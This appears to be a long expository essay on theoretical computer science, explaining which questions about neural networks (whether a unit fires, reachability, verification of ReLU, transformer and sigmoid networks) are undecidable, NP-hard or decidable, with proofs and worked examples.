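Each proof so far covers one question, such as whether a unit ever fires. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, shows that infinitely many questions about programs are undecidable. These questions concern what a program computes, meaning its output for each input, or the lack of output if it runs forever.

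In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) explain that Rice's theorem covers any property of programs that is both extensional and nontrivial. A property is extensional if, whenever two programs compute the same thing, either both have it or neither does. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

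For example, "returns 0 on the input 7" meets both conditions. "Has more than 100 lines" isn't extensional, because we can lengthen a program without changing what it computes.

### The proof

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which applies the theorem to AI alignment, gives the usual proof by reduction from the halting problem. Take a nontrivial extensional property P and a program that runs forever on every input. We can assume that this program lacks P. (If it has P, we use the opposite property, which is decidable exactly when P is.) Since P is nontrivial, some program q has it. Given any machine M and input w, we write a new program that does two things with its own input y:

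1. It runs M on w and ignores the result.
2. If M halts, it runs q on y and returns the output.

If M halts on w, the new program computes the same thing as q, so it has P. If M runs forever on w, the new program never gets past step 1 for any input y, so it lacks P. An algorithm that decides P would therefore decide the halting problem.

The proof also shows which answer, yes or no, cannot always be confirmed. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, give a stronger version of the theorem, in which for every nontrivial property P of this kind, either the halting problem or its complement reduces to P. If the halting problem reduces to P, no procedure can confirm every "no" answer, a standard fact that *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) also uses. Such a procedure could be used to confirm every case in which a machine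 runs forever, which is impossible. If the complement reduces to P, no procedure can confirm every "yes" answer.

### Treating the unit as the output

Whether a unit ever fires isn't an extensional property of a network, because two networks can compute the same thing with different units. Here are two networks whose input $x$ is a whole number, 0 or greater:

| | Unit $u$ | Unit $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
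| Network A | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | $u$ |
| Network B | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $v$ |

Networks A and B both return $x$, but $u$ fires on every positive input in A and never fires in B, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to the question of whether $u$ ever fires.

We can treat a unit as the output by regarding the network and that unit as a program that accepts an input if the unit ever fires on it. The set of inputs this program accepts is the unit's activation set. Whether this set is empty, infinite or equal to some other set is an extensional question, because the answer depends only on the set.

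We can combine Rice's proof with Siegelmann and Sontag's construction to extend the theorem to recurrent networks with exact rational values and unlimited running time. For any program, we can build a network whose halting neuron fires on exactly the inputs that the program accepts. If we do this for the new program in Rice's proof, the neuron's activation set is the set that q accepts if M halts on w, and empty if M doesn't halt. So every nontrivial property of activation sets is undecidable for these networks.

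The choice of output matters for ordinary programs too. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's version of the theorem is about the set of inputs a machine accepts. They point out that it doesn't cover whether a machine runs forever on some input. Rejecting an input and running forever on it have the same effect on the accepted set. Dantsin and Wolpert's version covers this question because it distinguishes between giving an output and giving none.

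Dantsin and Wolpert also prove a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, but their model has little to do with units. Their "RNN machine" is a program with infinitely many registers that hold whole numbers. It can increase and decrease these numbers, much like a two-counter machine, and it can also add vectors, multiply by a matrix and apply ReLU. The counting instructions alone are enough for any computation, and the proof would work without the others. A proof for networks with a fixed number of units still needs a construction like Siegelmann and Sontag's.

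The theorem covers the question of whether a network is robust, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. It also covers whether a network that sorts its inputs into groups keeps the groups well separated.

Whether a network runs in polynomial time isn't extensional, since a fast and a slow network can compute the same function. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't cover this question, but it is still undecidable. Given an input of length $n$, a program can simulate M on w for $n$ steps, then stop if M is still running and otherwise run for another $2^n$ steps. This program runs in polynomial time exactly when M never halts on w.

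### Systems that always finish

Rice's theorem doesn't help with a transformer that reads a text once and stops, even if we treat the unit as the output. Every run finishes, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange assume that each run takes at most polynomial time in the size of the transformer and the length of the text. All the activation sets are therefore decidable, whereas Rice's proof needs a system that can run forever if M never halts.

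Rice's theorem is false for systems that always halt. Whether a unit fires on the text "dog" is a nontrivial property of its activation set, and we can decide it by running the system once on that text. Matos (2016) notes in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that the theorem also fails for primitive recursive functions. These are the functions computable by programs that fix each loop's number of repetitions when the loop begins, so the programs always halt.

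Many questions about such systems are still undecidable, but each proof needs its own reduction, like the one from the tiling problem. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) uses a direct reduction from two-counter machines for state space models, which process a text by updating a list of numbers at each position.

*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) gives a replacement for Rice's theorem that applies to any class of always-halting programs that a computer can list one after another. Some properties in such a class are decidable because they depend on only finitely many inputs, and others because they concern how simple the program's behaviour is.

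Here is an example of the second kind, adapted to units. We number all the units in the class and put all texts in order. A unit has the property if, for every $n$, some unit numbered at most $n$ responds in the same way to the first $n$ texts. Unit $i$ agrees with itself, so we only have to check values of $n$ below $i$, which takes finitely many runs. The property is therefore decidable, although no finite number of the unit's responses can confirm it.

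Hoyrup proves that every property whose yes answers we can confirm is a combination of these two kinds. If one procedure can confirm a property from a program's text, another can confirm it by running the program, provided that it is given a number $k$ at least as large as the program's place in the list. The second procedure rules out each program up to $k$ as soon as that program's output differs from ours on some input. Meanwhile, it runs the first procedure on the text of each of these programs. Once it has ruled out or confirmed every program up to $k$, our program must have the property, because it is one of those programs and can never be ruled out.

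For units in such a class, this means that whatever a general method can confirm about an activation set from the weights, it can also confirm from the unit's responses and a limit on the unit's size. Working without the weights may take far longer.

A weaker analogue of Rice's theorem holds even for circuits with a finite number of on-off inputs, where we can always try every input pattern. Borchert and Stephan proved it for questions that depend only on how many patterns make the circuit output 1, such as whether that number is even. Unless the answer is the same for every number, such a question is at least as hard as any problem in the class UP, where each yes answer has exactly one proof of a certain kind that a computer can check quickly. Hemaspaandra and Rothe extend the result to problems where each yes answer has at most a constant number of such proofs.

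### The smallest repair to a neural circuit

Gurushankar and Grover (2021) apply Rice's theorem to neuroscience in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*. They start from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's idea that someone who understands a system should be able to fix it. Under their definition, reverse engineering a circuit requires being able to find the fewest changes that make it behave in a desired way.

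Their circuits are finite networks of nodes with directed links. Each node holds a number from a fixed set, the alphabet. At each time step, the node computes a new number from its current number, the numbers held by the nodes that link to it, and at most one input symbol. Some nodes are output nodes, and the first nonzero numbers they hold are the circuit's output. An intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step.

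An agent receives a complete description of the circuit and a list of goals. Each goal is a set of acceptable behaviours, such as all those in which an addictive stimulus is no longer rewarding. The agent must write a program of at most $M$ bits, which Gurushankar and Grover call a summary. For any goal on the list, the summary must find a smallest set of interventions that achieves it, or report "no solution" if this takes more than $L$ interventions. The summary may also make $Q$ queries, each of which reveals whether a given set of interventions achieves a given goal. The limit on $M$ prevents the agent from storing every possible answer.

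Gurushankar and Grover prove that if the alphabet is infinite, at least one goal is nontrivial and $Q$ is 0, no algorithm can do the agent's job for every circuit. With an infinite alphabet, the circuits can simulate any Turing machine, because they include Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. Suppose an algorithm could do the job. We could give it a circuit and query the resulting summary for the nontrivial goal. If the summary returns an empty list of interventions, the circuit already behaves acceptably. If it returns at least one intervention, or "no solution", the circuit doesn't. We could therefore decide a nontrivial property of what the circuit computes, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

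The proof uses only the difference between zero interventions and any other answer, so the hard part is recognising a circuit that needs no repair. The proof does not use the limit on $M$, so the theorem holds without it.

Other details of the definition do matter, including the requirement that the set of interventions be the smallest. Suppose the goal is to output 1 on every input, and the circuit has one output node, which starts at 0. Setting the output node to 1 at the first step always achieves this with one intervention. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, the agent could give this answer for every circuit without examining it.

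The theorem also depends on the ban on queries. If the summary could query whether the unmodified circuit already meets the goal, the answer would settle the undecidable question. When $L$ is 0, the summary needs no other information, so one query makes the task solvable for every circuit.

The alphabet must also be infinite. With a finite alphabet, the circuits are equivalent to finite automata, and Gurushankar and Grover note that the reverse engineering problems become decidable.

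### Two definitions without interventions

Gurushankar and Grover also consider two simpler definitions of reverse engineering. One requires the agent to determine whether a given node is ever active, meaning that it holds a nonzero number on at least one input. They prove this undecidable by a reduction from the problem of whether a Turing machine accepts no input, using a circuit whose output node becomes active exactly when the simulated machine accepts. (The printed proof mixes up yes and no, which is easy to correct.) They conclude that no algorithm can tell whether a node even represents a message of interest, such as a reward, but the theorem covers only the much simpler question of whether the node is ever active.

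The other definition requires the agent to determine whether the circuit's output is always within a factor of $k$ of a given function $f$. To prove this undecidable, we can build a circuit that simulates M on w for as many steps as its input $x$ has digits. If M is still running, the circuit outputs $f(x)$, and if M has halted, it outputs $k\lvert f(x)\rvert + 1$. The output is always within a factor of $k$ of $f$ exactly when M never halts on w. This circuit finishes on every input, so the question is undecidable even without unlimited running time. The paper's circuit may never give an output, because it waits for a simulated machine to finish.

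### Circuits that can be reverse engineered

Particular circuits can be easy, as three of Gurushankar and Grover's examples show:

- A grid of $N \times N$ nodes passes a message along its diagonal, and the goal is to deliver the message to some other node. The summary lists the nodes on a straight line from the diagonal to that node. It only has to keep track of two coordinates, so its size grows with the logarithm of $N$.
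- A "butterfly" network delivers two bits to both of two receivers, although each link can carry only one bit. It does this by sending a single bit over the middle link that shows whether the two bits differ. An intervention on the top link affects one receiver, on the bottom link the other, and on the middle link both.
- A network computes a fast Fourier transform in layers, and the goal is to change certain outputs and no others. With each step back from the output layer, a node affects twice as many outputs. To change four outputs with one intervention, the summary goes back two layers from one of them and uses a query to check whether that node works. If the number of outputs isn't a power of 2, one intervention can't be enough.

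In these examples, the summary can show where to intervene, based mainly on the wiring. For the brain's reward network, Gurushankar and Grover argue that the wiring isn't enough. Suppose one region sends a signal $H$ and another a signal $C$, and two further regions should each receive $H/2$. If both receive $H - C$, one intervention, setting $C$ to $H/2$, is enough. But if one receives $H/C$ instead, $C$ must be 2 for that region to receive $H/2$, so two interventions may be necessary. The links are the same in both cases, and a larger $C$ lowers both signals.

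### Questions by difficulty

We derived the table below by adapting Matos's classification of similar questions about functions, replacing the inputs on which a function is 0 with the inputs on which a unit fires. X is a fixed set of inputs, and a program can check whether an input belongs to it. "Only yes" means that some procedure eventually confirms every yes, but no procedure confirms every no.

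| Does the unit fire … | If the system always finishes | Reason | If it may run forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| on this input? | Both yes and no | One run settles it | Only yes |
| on some input? | Only yes | We can try inputs until it fires | Only yes |
| on no input? | Only no | One input on which it fires refutes this | Only no |
| only on X? | Only no | One input outside X on which it fires refutes this | Only no |
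| on all of X? | Only no | One input in X on which it stays silent refutes this | Neither |
| exactly on X? | Only no | Either of these two kinds of input refutes this | Neither |
| on exactly one input? | Neither | It may still fire for the first time, or again | Neither |
| on infinitely many inputs? | Neither | More firing inputs may or may not follow | Neither |

The entries describe classes of systems that are rich enough to simulate any program for a number of steps that grows with the input, as primitive recursive functions can. For such a class, they hold for the following sets X:

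- "Only on X" is undecidable when infinitely many inputs lie outside X. To see this, take a system that fires on the $n$-th input outside X if M halts on w within $n$ steps, and on nothing else. It fires only on X exactly when M never halts. If only a finite number of inputs lie outside X, we can try them all.
- "On all of X" is undecidable when X is infinite, by a similar argument. If X is finite, we can again try every member.
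- "Exactly on X" is undecidable whenever X is the activation set of some unit in the class. Either X or the set of inputs outside it is infinite, so we can take a unit that fires exactly on X and reverse its response to the $n$-th input in the infinite set if M halts within $n$ steps. If no unit in the class has X as its activation set, the answer is always no.

A transformer that reads a text once can't simulate M by itself, so the text has to contain a record of M's run, as in the tiling proof. For "only on X" to be undecidable, texts outside X must be able to hold these records. For example, they can if X is the set of texts that contain a particular symbol the tiles don't use.

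The tiling encoders also show why no procedure can confirm every yes or every no when we ask whether a unit fires on infinitely many inputs. If we drop the rule about the final tile, the unit fires on every correct record of the beginning of M's run. There are infinitely many of these records exactly when M never halts, so no procedure confirms every yes. If we keep the rule but let the record continue unchanged after M halts, the unit fires on infinitely many inputs exactly when M halts, so no procedure confirms every no.

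The question about exactly one input is easier, although the table has the same entry for both. We can try all inputs and keep a provisional answer, which is no until the unit fires, then yes, and then no for good if it fires on a second input. The provisional answer changes at most twice and is right in the end, but we may never know whether it will change again. Matos's classification implies that no such method works in general for infinitely many inputs, even if the answer may change any finite number of times. (Matos ranks the two questions as equally hard for programs that may run forever. But the provisional answer works there too, if we alternate between inputs.)

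Unlimited running time matters when the answer depends on the unit never firing on a particular input, because no finite run can confirm that. To refute "on all of X", for example, we would need to know that there is a member of X on which the unit never fires. For this row, the last column assumes that X is infinite. If X is finite but not empty, we can confirm a yes by waiting for the unit to fire on each member, but we can't confirm every no. In the "exactly on X" row, "neither" holds for every X except the empty set, for which the question is the same as "on no input".

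### Questions that stay decidable

Many questions about the description of a network are easy to answer. For example, we can find out whether a path leads from unit $v$ to unit $u$ by following the nonzero weights from $v$, using the same marking method that finds useless states in finite automata. This works even if the network can run forever. If there is no path from $v$ to $u$, changing $v$ can never affect $u$.

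But a path doesn't guarantee an effect. Suppose that $h$ is a halting neuron, that $v$ is always between 0 and 1, and that

$$u_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_t + h_t - 1)$$

A path connects $v$ to $u$, but while $h$ is 0, $u$ is 0 whatever the value of $v$. Changing $v$ can therefore affect $u$ only if the simulated machine halts. No algorithm can determine for every network whether one unit can ever affect another, even though it is easy to check whether a path connects them.

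We can also count a network's units, find its largest weight, or check whether a unit fires within 1,000 steps on a given input. Hemaspaandra and Rothe give the similar example of whether a Turing machine runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776.

Some easy checks prove that a unit never fires. If its inputs are never negative, none of its weights are positive, and its bias is at most 0, then its total is never positive. But a unit can also never fire for other reasons. For example, a halting neuron never fires if the machine its network simulates runs forever. No program can list correct checks that together identify every unit that never fires in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. If one could, we could confirm that a unit fires by running the network, or that it never fires by running the checks, and the halting problem would be decidable.

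## Where does undecidability end?

Every undecidability proof so far lets something grow without limit, such as the digits in a unit, the length of a text or the size of a graph. If these are limited, many of the questions become decidable because an algorithm can try every case, though this may take too long to be practical.

### Recurrent networks with fixed-width numbers

In fixed-width arithmetic, every number uses the same number of bits, so a recurrent network with $k$ units of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{kb}$ states. Each combination of values acts as one state of a finite automaton, as in Gurushankar and Grover's proof for circuits with a finite alphabet.

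If the input stays the same, the network must return to an earlier state within $2^{kb}$ steps, and from then on it only repeats itself. A unit that hasn't fired by then never will, so we can decide the question by running the network for that many steps.

The wait can be very long. Ten units of 8 bits each have $2^{80}$ states, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. Going through all of them at a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years.

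We can stop sooner if a state repeats early. We can detect this without storing every state by running two copies of the network, one twice as fast as the other, until their states match. If each state led to a randomly chosen one, the first repeat would typically come after about a trillion steps, which takes less than half an hour. But a network that works as a counter can pass through a large share of its states before repeating one. No known method is fast in every case. The 2020 paper on the PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits gives a reason by proving that its version of the question is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

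If the network reads one symbol per step, we can also decide whether any input makes the unit fire. The marking method for useless states works here, with up to $2^{80}$ states to mark. If some input makes the unit fire, an input with fewer than $2^{80}$ symbols does, because a shortest such input never puts the network in the same state twice.

These answers apply to the network with rounding, which may behave differently from the ideal network. For example, the two-unit network in the 64-bit format behaves differently from its ideal version on a row of 27 ones.

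### Transformers with a limit on text length

Satisfiability, the question of whether a transformer encoder accepts any text, is undecidable by the reduction from the tiling problem. It becomes decidable if we only allow texts of up to $n$ tokens, since there are finitely many to try. Trying them all can still be infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens.

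Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the difficulty of this bounded problem depends on how we write the limit $n$:

- If we write $n$ in unary, as a row of $n$ marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If we write $n$ in binary, it is NEXPTIME-complete.

In the NP-complete version, the accepted text serves as a certificate for a yes answer, which can be checked quickly by running the encoder on that text once. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which certificates can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time.

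Writing $n$ in unary or binary doesn't change the amount of work, but complexity theorists measure it relative to the length of the question. A limit of a million tokens takes a million marks in unary and only 20 digits in binary. The accepted text can therefore be exponentially longer than the question when $n$ is written in binary.

The proof that the limited question is hard uses the same encoder as the proof that the unlimited question is undecidable, but it limits the size of the triangle.

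For some simple transformers, the bounded question is easy. Feng and Stiller study whether any prompt of limited length makes a language model reveal protected content. If the model chooses its output deterministically, the problem is NP-complete in general, and certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete. (A problem is in co-NP if its "no" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly.) But they also find a case that is solvable in polynomial time, and it translates easily to a single unit.

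Suppose a transformer has one attention head, which gives the token at position $i$ a positive weight $b_i$ and a value $v_i$. Both depend only on that token and its position. A unit with bias $\beta$ then receives the total

$$\beta + \frac{\sum_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, doesn't change the sign. The unit therefore fires exactly when

$$\sum_i b_i (v_i + \beta) > 0$$

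Each position now contributes its own term, so we can choose the token with the largest term at each position separately. With 50,000 tokens and ten positions, we compare 500,000 terms instead of trying $10^{47}$ texts.

Feng and Stiller's algorithm also allows earlier layers, as long as each position's weight and value depend only on a short stretch of text. With two heads in the layer, the total contains two fractions with different denominators, and we can no longer choose the tokens independently. Exact certification is then co-NP-complete, as it is for two global attention layers with one head each.

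### Transformers with a limit on precision

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is also decidable when the length of the text is unlimited but the number of bits per value is fixed. This is because a transformer with limited precision can't distinguish some long texts from shorter ones.

For example, suppose a unit adds 1 for every $a$ in the text and stores the total in 8 bits. If the total stops at 255, 300 $a$s have the same effect as 255. If it starts again from 0 after 255, they have the same effect as 44. Either way, we can shorten the text without changing the unit's value.

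The general proof assumes that the position encodings repeat every $p$ tokens. We divide the text into blocks of $p$ tokens, so that removing whole blocks doesn't change the encodings of the tokens that remain. At each boundary between blocks, we make a table of what the attention heads would compute from the text so far, with entries for every vector that occurs in the computation. Since every entry has a fixed number of bits, there are only finitely many possible tables. In a long enough text, two boundaries must have the same table, and we can cut out everything between them as long as we keep at least one copy of each kind of block. We need that copy because hardmax depends on which score is the highest.

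So if an encoder accepts some text, it accepts one below a certain length, and we can try all texts up to that length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange put this length at about $2^{s^6}$, where $s$ is the encoder's size, which they define as the sum of its vocabulary size, number of layers, number of heads per layer, vector length, period $p$ and bits per value. An encoder with two symbols, one layer, one head, vectors of two numbers, a period of 1 and 8 bits per value has size 15, and its limit is a number with about 3.4 million digits.

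This puts the problem in NEXPTIME. It is also NEXPTIME-hard if the position encodings can be arbitrary, so we can't expect a fast general method. The hardness proof doesn't cover encodings with a short period, because its encoder has to recognise texts that are too long, which takes a period as long as the permitted text. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* shows that each of the same two restrictions also makes the problem decidable for state space models.

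Fixed precision allows an exact description of what some transformers can recognise. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) restates a 2025 result by Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell that such transformers with global attention recognise exactly the sets of texts definable in a temporal logic whose only operator for time refers to the past. Every such set has a finite automaton that recognises it.

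The paper also points out that the order of additions can change the result in fixed-width arithmetic. In the 64-bit format, for example, $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ is $2^{53}$, but $2^{53} + (1 + 1)$ is $2^{53} + 2$. The order in which softmax adds its terms can therefore affect whether a unit fires.

### Feedforward networks of ReLU units

A feedforward network can take infinitely many real-valued inputs, even if they are restricted to values between 0 and 1. If its units are ReLUs, we can still decide whether a given unit ever activates, even with exact arithmetic.

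Each ReLU either passes its total on or outputs 0. Once we fix which ReLUs output 0, the network is linear, and the question becomes a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A network with $m$ ReLUs has at most $2^m$ on/off patterns, so we can check them one at a time, although 300 ReLUs can have up to $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use this idea to correct a well-known proof about reachability, the question of whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given range. Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. To show that the problem is in NP, they used the input itself as the certificate, but they didn't prove that some suitable input has few enough digits to check in polynomial time.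 Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern as the certificate instead. Their approach also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

### A unit that tests a logical formula

In the other half of the proof, Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

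To see how a unit can test a formula, take these four clauses with two variables:

- $x$ or $y$
- $x$ or not $y$
- not $x$ or $y$
- not $x$ or not $y$

They can't all hold, because each of the four choices for $x$ and $y$ breaks exactly one clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not $x$" has the value $1 - x$. One ReLU per clause can then detect whether the input breaks it. The ReLU subtracts the values of the clause's two parts from 1, which for the first clause gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. We can add up the four results and subtract them from 1:

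$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)\big)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, exactly one of the inner ReLUs is 1, so $g$ is 0. But the unit fires whenever $x$ and $y$ are both strictly between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, all four inner ReLUs are 0, so $g$ is 1. So $g$ tests the formula correctly only if we restrict the inputs to 0 and 1.

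We can't do this just by restricting the inputs to a range, because any range that contains 0 and 1 also contains 0.5. Katz and colleagues had added a small network to each input for this purpose. Its output should have been in a certain narrow range only for inputs close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange point out that it is in this range for every input from 0 to 1. They replace it with a network that computes

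$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is 0 only when $x$ is 0 or 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, $-z$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. We can call this distance $d(x)$ and subtract it for every input:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_i d(x_i) - \sum_j v_j\Big)$$

Here $v_j$ is the ReLU for clause $j$. This is a small variation on Sälzer and Lange's construction, where the question is whether an output takes one exact value. The table compares the two units, and the last column shows what happens without the fourth clause, when $x = y = 1$ satisfies the formula.

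| Input $(x, y)$ | $g$, four clauses | $h$, four clauses | $h$, first three clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit $h$ works for every formula in which the variables within each clause are different. If some choice of values satisfies the formula, $h$ is 1 on that input. If no choice does, rounding each number in any input between 0 and 1 to 0 or 1 gives an input that breaks some clause. Before rounding, each part of that clause had a value equal to its variable's distance $d$, so the clause's ReLU was at least 1 minus the sum of these distances. The distances and the ReLU therefore add up to at least 1, so $h$ is 0.

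So $h$ fires on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Satisfiability is easy to decide for formulas with two variables per clause but NP-complete for formulas with three. Determining whether a ReLU unit ever fires is therefore NP-hard, even when only one layer of ReLUs comes before it.

Other restrictions on the network don't make reachability much easier. It remains NP-hard if each ReLU has only one input with a nonzero weight, provided that we can set conditions on several outputs. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), shows that it also remains NP-hard if the weights and biases are limited to three values: one negative number, zero and one positive number.

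In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) apply the result to stable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable if its total is never negative or never positive over the whole range of inputs. In the first case it only passes on its total, and in the second it always outputs 0, so we can simplify the network. Zhong and colleagues conclude that checking whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard, because we can put a ReLU after the output of any network.

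Their short argument doesn't separate the two kinds of stability, but the unit $h$ does. When a formula has at least three variables, setting them all to 0.5 makes the total inside $h$ negative. So $h$ is stable exactly when it never fires, that is, when the formula is unsatisfiable. Strictly speaking, this makes stability co-NP-hard and instability NP-hard, but an algorithm for one also solves the other. NP-hardness is about the worst case, and solvers can settle the question for many neurons in practice.

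### Sigmoid and tanh with exact arithmetic

Older networks often use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{e^x + 1}$$

or the similar function tanh. These functions have no linear pieces, so we can't go through on/off patterns. With exact real arithmetic, nobody knows whether an algorithm can always answer questions about such networks.

The difficulty comes from the exponential function. In 1951 Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, and "for all" and "there is". He asked whether such an algorithm exists if the statements may also contain $e^x$. This question is still open.

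*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verifying certain smooth networks is decidable exactly when Tarski's extended problem is. It is straightforward to show that verification is decidable if Tarski's problem is. The condition $y = \sigma(x)$ is the same as $(e^x + 1)\,y = e^x$, and a similar equation works for tanh, so any question about the network becomes a statement about real numbers and $e^x$.

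The other direction requires a network that can express multiplication and exponentials. Isac and colleagues first construct the natural logarithm from three activation functions: sigmoid, tanh and a less common one called NLReLU, which is $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1)$. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ln x = \sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \mathrm{NLReLU}(x)$$

The verification question can express the inverse functions as conditions, even though a network can't compute them directly. We ask whether there are inputs $a$ and $b$ for which $\sigma(a)$ and $\tanh(b)$ both equal $x$. If so, $a$ is $\sigma^{-1}(x)$ and $b$ is $\tanh^{-1}(x)$. For $x = 1/2$, the formula gives $0 - 1.099 + 0.405 \approx -0.693$, which matches $\ln(1/2)$.

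Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since for positive numbers $c = ab$ is the same as $\ln c = \ln a + \ln b$. We can also express a restricted exponential function, $e^{1/(1+x^2)}$. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that an algorithm for statements with this function would be enough to solve Tarski's problem.

The proof that a negative answer to Tarski's question would make verification undecidable needs NLReLU. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer would still make verification decidable, but a negative answer might not make it undecidable.

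Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no unexpected algebraic equations. For instance, it implies that no polynomial equation with integer coefficients connects $e$ and $e^e$. This matters because an algorithm can prove that two numbers differ by computing enough digits, but it cannot prove that they are equal this way. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) uses the result to show that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if the conjecture holds.

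Recent work hasn't settled the question. In September 2026, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still described a positive answer as a conjecture. There has been progress on related problems:

- *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) studies whether a natural list of axioms settles every statement about the real numbers with $e^x$, assuming Schanuel's conjecture for real numbers. If it does, we can decide any statement by searching for a proof of it and a proof of its negation at the same time. For the exponential function restricted to inputs between −1 and 1, the paper proves a step of the argument without assuming the conjecture.
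- *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) considers statements that contain the integer powers of a fixed number instead of the whole exponential function. It also lists earlier decidable cases, including statements that apply a function such as $e^x$ only once. These cover a network with a single sigmoid unit and any number of ReLUs.

### Networks with one sigmoid layer

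Ivanov and colleagues also prove a result for one hidden layer that doesn't depend on Schanuel's conjecture. Take a unit with the value $\sigma(2x - 3y)$. If we let $p = e^{-x}$ and $q = e^{-y}$, this value becomes

$$\frac{q^3}{q^3 + p^2}$$

The exponentials are gone, so Tarski's original algorithm can answer questions about the unit. If the weights are fractions, we first rescale the inputs to make the weights whole numbers. The method fails for a second sigmoid layer, because that layer would apply the exponential function to fractions like this one.

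Their theorem requires $e^b$ to be rational for every bias $b$ in the hidden layer, and has a similar requirement for the limits on the inputs. These assumptions exclude almost all real networks, although Ivanov and colleagues call them mild. Any bias stored on a computer is rational, and Johann Lambert showed in the 18th century that $e^b$ is irrational for every rational $b$ except 0.

The following argument, which isn't in the paper, removes the requirement. If all the biases and input limits are rational, every constant in the formula is a power of $t = e^{1/k}$ for some whole number $k$. Tarski's method reduces the question to whether certain polynomials in $t$ with integer coefficients are positive, negative or zero. Because $t$ is transcendental, such a polynomial is zero only if all its coefficients are zero, and we can find the sign of any other polynomial by computing enough digits.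 The question is therefore decidable for ordinary networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids.

### Approximate answers

The problem also becomes decidable if we allow a small error. Ivanov and colleagues show that reachability for sigmoid networks is "δ-decidable", which means that an algorithm can solve it if we relax every condition by a small rational amount δ. Isac and colleagues describe a version in which a single output only has to come within some tolerance ε of 0, instead of reaching it exactly. They cite an earlier proof that this version is NP-complete for a broad class of activation functions that includes ReLU and sigmoid.

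We can see why by considering a single unit (this argument, too, is a derivation). Suppose all inputs are between 0 and 1. We can divide the input range into smaller and smaller boxes and calculate upper and lower limits for the unit's total in each box. These limits get as close as we like to the largest total the unit can receive. If this largest total is above 0, we eventually find that the unit fires for some input, and if it is below 0, we eventually find that the unit never fires. The calculation may go on forever only if the largest total is exactly 0.

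The definition of firing therefore matters. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any combination of linear conditions into the question of whether one output can be at least 0. A unit fires only if its total is strictly above 0, and whether that can happen could be easier to decide. By the argument above, this question is at least semi-decidable when the inputs are bounded.

On real computers, sigmoid networks use fixed-width numbers, so questions about them are decidable whatever the answer to Tarski's problem. But finite precision doesn't necessarily make verification easier. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks with low-precision integers is PSPACE-hard if the conditions are about the bits of the numbers, whereas verification with exact arithmetic and linear conditions is only NP-complete.

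### Questions about circuits

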